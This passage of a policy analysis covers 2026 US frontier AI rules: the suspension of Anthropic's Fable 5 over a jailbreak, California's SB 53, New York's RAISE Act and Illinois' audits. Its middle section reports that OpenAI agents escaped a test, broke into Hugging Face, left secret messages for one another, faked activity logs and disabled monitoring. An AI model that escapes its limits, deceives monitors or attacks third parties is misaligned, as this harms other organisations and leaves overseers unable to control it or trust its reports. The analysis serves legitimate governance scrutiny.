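OpenAI got similar treatment without a public order. At the government's request, it postponed the full launch of GPT-5.6 and on 26 June released it only to a small group of government-approved partners. CNA reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted the case for extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". OpenAI also considered the government's reviews unsustainable.

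OpenAI could have refused, since Executive Order 14409 made access voluntary. But it received the request while its main competitor's best models were switched off, and it had good reason to think Commerce might send it a letter too. In July, Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's process. This is the best evidence so far that voluntary access can bind in practice, but its binding force depends on a threat of compulsion.

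The delay also weakens the suspicion that officials were only punishing Anthropic, because it means that within two weeks of the export order they had also restricted the release of a model from Anthropic's largest rival. There were reasons to suspect punishment. Anthropic was already on the Pentagon's blacklist, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Officials have not explained why they used a formal order against Anthropic and a request to its rival.

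### The order as a safety measure

The government's strongest argument is that it had to act quickly. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, only safeguards keep the public from using Mythos's hacking abilities. If someone finds a way past them, officials may have little time to investigate before attackers use it. On this argument, which Loveless sets out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical dispute later. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. In his account, the order was a last resort against a company that had put its product ahead of safety.

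Anthropic replies that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. The jailbreak had made Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the exploit, even its own small Haiku 4.5. Both accounts could be true, since exploit code is a kind of weapon even when much weaker models can write it. If both are, switching off Fable 5 removed very little of the danger.

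Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake, but the government has published nothing that contradicts them. Kessler said the order rested on an evaluation of the risks, and when members asked who had done it, he pointed to CAISI, the government's testing centre. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers had a high opinion of safeguards that Commerce had considered inadequate.

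Anthropic also objects to the standard the order implied. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling products over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the standard applied to everyone. Reddie also considers perfect resistance unattainable. The objection would fail if Commerce had found something worse than a narrow jailbreak, but only the government knows whether it did.

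The order also had drawbacks for safety. The organisations that lost access to Mythos 5 had been using it to find flaws in their own systems before attackers did. A forum essay, *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls*, points out that Anthropic had invited scrutiny by loudly warning about its model's cyber abilities. Other developers may conclude that it is safer to keep quiet about what their own models can do.

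By Derja's test, the episode counts as governance more clearly than almost anything done under the state laws or the EU's rules, because it stopped a deployed product and led to a change in its design. It did poorly on her criterion that a constraint outlast the controversy. The licence requirement ended after 18 days and set no standard for the next model, so other developers learned that Commerce could shut them down but did not learn what would lead it to do so.

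Anthropic wants Congress to give the government such a power, with a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. Amodei had called for a power to block dangerous releases only days before the letter arrived. The FRONTIER Act requires an imminent catastrophic risk for a suspension, so a narrow jailbreak that exposed flaws weaker models could also find would probably not justify one.

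## How the laws applied to the AI agent break-ins of 2026

Commerce issued its June order against Anthropic because it feared people would use an AI model to hack. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, programs that pursue a task with little supervision, escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, though nobody had told them to attack it. The break-in was the first practical test of the new frontier AI laws, and California officials concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it.

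OpenAI's agents also hijacked a German website in May, according to a Reuters report relayed by Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, IBTimes UK reports. In September OpenAI disclosed unexpected contact between its agents and sites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have both said their systems also hacked into places they should not have.

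### SB 53's definition applied to Hugging Face

OpenAI was still testing the agents, but that alone does not exempt the attack from SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents to Cal OES, the state's emergency office. According to the text of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a report must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model, so the legislature expected some incidents to happen before release. The attack does, however, have to match one of four descriptions:

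| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury | No match: the agents attacked another company's systems, with no reported injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No match: the right kind of conduct, but far too little damage |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | No match: OpenAI lost control, but with no reported injuries |
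| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The attack was both a cyber attack without meaningful human oversight and an escape from the developer's control, and the act's catastrophic-risk clause lists both. But it injured nobody, so to meet the clause it would have had to cause more than a billion dollars of damage. In September Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, according to Singh, in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. Damage to the company would have had to equal almost 8 per cent of that price to reach a billion dollars.

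The loss-of-control clause does not apply to the break-ins, but only because nobody was hurt. NPR reports that OpenAI told the state attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The clause would require OpenAI to report only the incidents that killed or injured someone.

### The deception clause and the exception for evaluations

Only the deception clause could plausibly have covered the attack, because it requires no injury. An independent investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. Faking a log looks like deceiving whoever monitors it, but OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to beat the test rather than fool the people running it.

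The act exempts deception only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". That exception is narrower than KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* suggests when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off their usual safety filters to measure this accurately. A test of whether a model would deceive its developer would clearly qualify. A hacking test probably would not, unless OpenAI had designed it to find out whether the models would also attack OpenAI's own controls.

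The remaining condition, a materially higher catastrophic risk, is the vaguest, and the act does not specify how to measure the increase. Agents that broke into a company to cheat on a test arguably showed no tendency towards mass killing, but it is equally arguable that hundreds of agents coordinating an attack against their developer's wishes made a much larger attack more likely. The developer judges this first, because it decides whether to file a report.

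On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state agency Cal OES, told an Assembly hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He spoke about two weeks before METR and Redwood published their findings, which are the best public evidence of deception. Cal OES later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it does not settle whether this incident met the deception clause.

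A later disclosure may fit the clause better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to the Associated Press. If they did so in ordinary work, the exception for evaluations would not apply. The state would still have to show deception and a materially higher catastrophic risk.

### Whom OpenAI told

OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed a breach without knowing who was responsible. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but did not name them. European Commission officials have said that OpenAI told them before it told the public.

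There is no public evidence that OpenAI also filed a report with Cal OES, though it could have done so voluntarily and in confidence. Even if SB 53 had applied, the 15-day deadline for an incident discovered on 21 July would have been 5 August, after the news was public.

A wider reporting duty could have made more difference earlier in the year. OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. SB 53 did not require the company to report that activity, but a report then might have led officials to ask how it was containing its agents. The state alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI ignored or missed the warning signs.

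### The European and New York definitions

The EU's definition of a serious incident is much wider. It includes serious harm to property, though whether copying a company's data counts as such harm is debatable. The code of practice, which OpenAI signed, is clearer because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately. The Hugging Face attack would almost certainly qualify as one. If the Commission's account is right, OpenAI met the five-day deadline.

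The AI Act may not cover models still in testing, but GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, is more likely to be covered because OpenAI had already given selected partners access to it in June. The attack came a few weeks before the Commission could fine model providers, though the Commission has since questioned OpenAI about the attack.

New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force. Its final definition closely follows California's, so it would probably have led to the same argument over deception. The version that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 was broader, as was California's SB 1047. Both covered the critical failure of technical controls and a model acting without a user's request, if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The escape of OpenAI's agents fits those descriptions much better than anything in SB 53, although OpenAI could still have disputed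 that the escape increased the risk.

### What authorities did with other laws

American authorities used older powers. On 3 August, a coalition of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Three weeks later Alabama, one of those states, announced a subpoena, which legally compels a reply (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026).

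Attorney General Bonta served California's own subpoena at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes it as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI. He sued in November, and the caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited two older laws and not SB 53. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. It also says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

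This case made public the figure of more than 80 losses of control. According to NPR, that is higher than any figure OpenAI had disclosed publicly. Investigators therefore obtained information that SB 53's reporting system had not produced. IBTimes UK cautions that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyber attacks.

The financial penalty could still be small. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and the complaint names two OpenAI entities. If the court treated 80 losses of control as one violation each, the total would be:

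80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000

That is less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. A court could count violations differently, for example by counting misleading statements to customers. But the order Bonta wants, which would change how OpenAI tests its models, matters far more to a company of this size. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on any of the claims. OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack.

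A senior FTC official confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over potential dangers to consumers, Singh reports. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot have been its original cause.

Criminal law is harder to apply. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that the same intrusion by a foreign state would likely have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and led to an indictment or sanctions. But the act generally requires intentional access, and prosecutors would struggle to show that anyone at OpenAI intended its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems.

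### The pauses OpenAI chose

OpenAI interrupted its own work before any authority did. The day before it announced the Hugging Face attack, it disclosed that it had paused a different pre-release model, which had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. After the attack, it also paused part of its work on frontier models, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. On 18 August, it reported that it had tightened containment, expanded monitoring and slowed some training while it assessed its safeguards. Axios reported that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on models it was preparing to deploy.

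SB 53 could not have caused these pauses even if the attack had been reportable, because a developer can file its report and keep training. By Derja's test, a halt in development is a more substantial result than a filed report. But OpenAI decided how much to stop and when to resume. Its update on 18 August came two weeks after the letter from the 15 states, so concern about legal action may have been one of its reasons.

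### Proposals to change the rules

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to The Next Web, the company wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, defined as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that models cannot get around a company's internal controls.

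This definition would cover the Hugging Face attack without requiring an injury. It might not cover the agents' hijacking of the German website if they took no confidential information there, and it would not cover an escape in which a model attacked nobody else. A duty to monitor does not include a duty to report, so the amendment would need both for the state to learn the results of the monitoring.

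Some reports described the request as a reversal. Diario TI disputes this because OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom asked for state rules to match federal and international ones but did not name SB 53. Either way, the company has become more willing to accept specific duties under state law.

On 4 September, the legislators who wrote the three state frontier laws, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, called on the leading companies to negotiate a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework, with third parties verifying compliance, as reported in KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They wrote that the framework would not replace government action, but that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could respond. The proposal would not amend any law, and the White House accord that six companies signed later that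 month set no common pace for development.

### Whether the laws failed

Wiener thinks the veto of SB 1047 was a mistake and that the bill would have covered the attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode adds that the bill would have allowed California to start work on mandatory audits. The METR and Redwood investigation shows why audits might matter. OpenAI limited it to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, whereas an auditor with legal powers could have insisted on examining activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded.

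Defenders of SB 53 reply that the legislature wrote it for much larger harms. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met the law's thresholds when it passed. If a lower threshold required companies to report every loss of control, officials might also receive hundreds of minor cases and overlook a serious one.

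This reply explains the wording of the law better than it justifies it. The legislature's findings describe incident reporting as a way to inform authorities promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks", but most of the definition of an incident applies only after harm, and the deception clause is too vague to give officials a reliable warning. The attack exposed a gap in what the law covers rather than a failure to enforce it, and the legislature could close much of that gap by amending one definition.

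Newsom's office told Mission Local that the state designed SB 53 to adapt to new threats. But the act's required annual review of definitions does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident. Cal OES will publish its first annual report in January, and it could accurately count no critical safety incidents in a year when one company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times.

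## New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 and the audit laws

New York and Illinois have both enacted frontier AI laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. Both follow SB 53 closely but go further in some respects. New York has set up an office to run its law and requires incident reports within 72 hours, and Illinois will require large developers to hire outside auditors from 2028.

### How the RAISE Act lost its ban on dangerous releases

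State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025. The first version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required a yearly independent audit and protected whistleblowers. The maximum fine was 5 per cent of what a developer had spent on computing to train its frontier models, and 15 per cent for a later violation.

The legislature removed the audit and the whistleblower protection before it passed the bill in June 2025 and sent it to Governor Kathy Hochul. Legislators also replaced the percentages with fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million.

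The version that passed, print 6953-B in the New York State Senate's records, still banned dangerous releases. A large developer could not deploy a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, through either certain weapons or a model committing a serious crime without meaningful human intervention. Deploying a model included using it, except for purposes such as training and evaluation, so the ban could have covered a model that only the developer's own staff used. The attorney general could also have asked a court to stop a violation.

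Hochul signed this text on 19 December 2025, only after the legislature had agreed to amend it in the new year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her signing memorandum, in which she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Her announcement, in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, described the deal as building on California's law to create a "unified benchmark". She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026.

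| Subject | Bill passed in June 2025 | Deal announced in December 2025 | Amendment signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | "Large" developers | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | Not mentioned | No ban |
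| Incidents to report | Include failed controls and unrequested autonomous behaviour, if these show an increased risk | Not defined | California's four kinds |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk |
| Outside audit | None | Not mentioned | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders under the act | Yes | Not mentioned | No |
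| Dedicated state office | No | Yes | Yes, with power to make rules |

The June text was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after it became law. The amendment that moved the start to 2027 became law eight days later, so, read literally, New York had a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases for about a week. Nobody is known to have tried to use the ban, and a legal note on Mondaq had given 1 January 2027 as the start date since the signing.

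Hochul's complaint had some basis, because the June text did not define unreasonable risk and a company could have paid millions for misjudging it. The EU's Article 55 has a similar problem. But the amendment gave a new state office the power to write rules, so the legislature could have kept the ban and let that office define the term. CSIS finds the same pattern in other states up to June 2026, where the most demanding bills failed and the ones that became law were modest and close to what companies already did.

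The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adds provisions that the June bill lacked. A large developer must follow its own published framework, as in California, and must tell the state about risks from internal use. The casualty threshold fell from 100 people to more than 50. Frontier developers with less revenue must also report incidents, although the attorney general can seek the main penalties only from large developers. Assemblymember Alex Bores, the bill's other sponsor, called the result "the strongest AI transparency law in the country". His claim is defensible on deadlines and oversight, but the act lacks the whistleblower protection that California's law provides.

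### What New York requires from January 2027

A company that already complies with SB 53 has done much of the work, since the two states require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The remaining duties differ more:

- **Registration:** a large developer files a disclosure statement with its names, addresses, contacts and main owners. It renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the details change.
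- **Incident reports:** any frontier developer reports a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.
- **Quarterly risk summaries:** these cover risk from internal use, as in California, but the state has to agree to any change of schedule. Current guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after the end of each quarter, the National Law Review reports.
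- **Fees:** large developers share the cost of running the law.

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current registration statement. This is a little like a licence, but the statement describes the company rather than its models, and the act gives officials no express power to reject it because a model is dangerous. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after a hearing, or $365,000 for a full year. Unlike California, which has no such register, New York will also publish a list of the companies that have filed, so outsiders will have an official record of which companies accept that they are large frontier developers.

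The attorney general can sue a large developer for the more serious breaches, which include failing to report an incident, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, and departing from the company's own framework. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The act does not provide for court orders to change a company's conduct, but it leaves other laws intact, so New York could seek such an order under an older law, as California did with OpenAI.

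### The new office and its powers

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of New York's Department of Financial Services, administers the RAISE Act. On 21 September 2026 Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, deputy director for the RAISE Act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The state has budgeted $10.4 million for computer systems and staff to implement the law. That is about the yearly budget of CAISI, the federal testing centre. The state has not settled the office's final size, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк усиливает контроль за ИИ*.

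In November New York opened a portal through which large developers must register by 1 January. At the same time, The Paypers reports, Hochul launched a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, to evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. Attorney General Letitia James warned companies about penalties in September and announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, the day after California sued OpenAI.

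It is less clear how closely DIGIT can supervise developers. Hochul's December 2025 announcement promised an office that would "assess large frontier developers", which the note on Mondaq took to mean evaluating their compliance. The final act uses "assessed" only to mean charging developers their share of the office's costs. DIGIT must review incident reports, but the act gives it no express right to inspect a company or test a model. The Binghamton centre will therefore probably need developers' permission to test any model that the public cannot use.

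DIGIT's power to make rules may prove more useful. The office can consider additional reporting requirements, including on what happens after an incident, if it finds that they would help safety and transparency. It might require companies to report losses of control that injure nobody, the kind that OpenAI did not have to report in California. New York could thus try to close the gap without passing another law, though a company could object that the legislature defined reportable incidents and that the office cannot widen the definition.

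Hochul is also considering a requirement for emergency shutdown mechanisms, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). That would bring back one of the main provisions of California's vetoed SB 1047.

### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. It mostly follows the California and New York laws, but it is the first state frontier AI law to require independent audits.

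The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year before its audit requirement. From that date, large developers must register with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and frontier developers must report incidents to that agency and the attorney general within 72 hours. Transparency reports and whistleblower protections also begin then. The duty to publish a framework begins on 1 January 2028. The duty to hire an auditor every year begins on the same date, or 90 days after a company first becomes a large developer. The act sets no deadline for finishing the first audit, so the public may not see a report until well into 2028 or later.

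Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an audit works as follows:

1. The developer chooses an auditor with demonstrated competence, including experience of working with experts on frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on its findings.
2. The auditor gets all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The developer can require it to read the documents on the premises and can restrict note-taking.
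3. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the section of the act on frameworks and disclosure. It describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state.

The auditor judges whether the company kept its promises, but does not have to judge whether those promises were good enough or whether the model is safe. This addresses Brundage's complaint about the lack of outside checks, but not his complaint that the policy could be garbage. The audit also does not cover the separate section on incident reports, so the auditor does not have to check whether the company hid an incident from the state unless the company's own framework covers such reports.

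The independence rules are stricter than anything in the White House accord, though the developer still picks and pays the auditor. State officials are entitled only to the redacted report and must trust the developer's reasons for any redactions. New York's first draft would have let the attorney general read the whole report on request.

The delay until 2028 is easier to defend. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that it gives people in AI safety about a year and a half to build the expertise for these audits. An auditor starting in January 2028 would have little to examine under Illinois law, because the framework duty begins the same day, but large developers should by then have two years of records from California.

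### California's laws on auditors

California passed two laws on AI audits in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. They set standards for auditors but do not require frontier developers to undergo an audit, despite the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

California's SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write rules for independent verification organisations, which would check whether AI systems comply with laws and standards. The rules will cover these organisations' qualifications and independence. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. According to a legal note on Mondaq, from 2029 auditors must meet the law's registration and independence requirements and keep their records for at least ten years. The law bars anyone unregistered from offering or conducting the audits it covers in California.

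On their own, these laws create a supply of approved auditors but don't require frontier developers to hire them. Illinois does require some developers to. A San Francisco developer may need an auditor that meets Illinois' rules from 2028 and, if AB 1405 covers that kind of audit, California's from 2029. That month, Newsom signed SB 1119, which does make independent audits compulsory in California, but for the child safety of companion chatbots.

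### The state laws compared

| Question | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit in 2028 |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are at risk | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
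| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Registration | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Own whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Status on 4 December 2026 | In force | Enacted but not yet in force | Enacted but not yet in force |

Connecticut's SB 5 also regulates frontier developers and sets rules on chatbots and young people's safety, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Connecticut and Virginia also have state-recognised frameworks for AI audits, according to the note on Mondaq. SB 53 remains the only state law whose main duties on frontier developers have clearly begun.

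### Whether the state laws act as a national rule

KPMG (2026) suggests that the California, New York and Illinois laws could become a de facto national standard. This seems likely for disclosure, because a large developer will write one safety framework for all three states, and anyone in the country can read it. Where the laws differ, companies tend to follow the strictest. A developer that must report an incident to New York within 72 hours gains little from California's 15-day deadline, and an audit report published for Illinois is public everywhere. A developer could not avoid New York's law by moving its headquarters, because the law covers any frontier model deployed in the state.

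In *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, Adam Thierer and Kevin Frazier, two critics of state AI regulation, accuse legislators in California, Colorado, Illinois and New York of trying to impose their will on the rest of the country. The objection has some merit, since a voter in Texas has no say over Illinois' audit rules. It would be stronger if these laws restricted what models could do, but so far they mostly require companies to disclose information. Two of the companies with the most duties also supported the Illinois bill.

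Their support may have been partly strategic. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed what it called "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the state laws into federal law and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A company that expects federal law to copy the state laws has a good reason to help shape them. Pritzker said at the signing that Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation, the Springfield Business Journal reports.

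To try to preserve its audit requirement, Illinois lets developers comply by following an equivalent federal law only if that law also requires independent audits that are at least roughly as strict. New York's version of this clause covers only incident reports. Neither clause would protect the state's law if Congress expressly displaced it.

The similarity between the laws also limits what the extra ones add. From 2028, all three states could penalise a large developer for breaking a promise in its framework, but the penalties for a first violation would total at most $3 million, or 0.015 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. The states define a critical safety incident in the same way, so all three laws have the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. The main gain from having three laws is that a company can no longer rely on one attorney general deciding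 not to sue.
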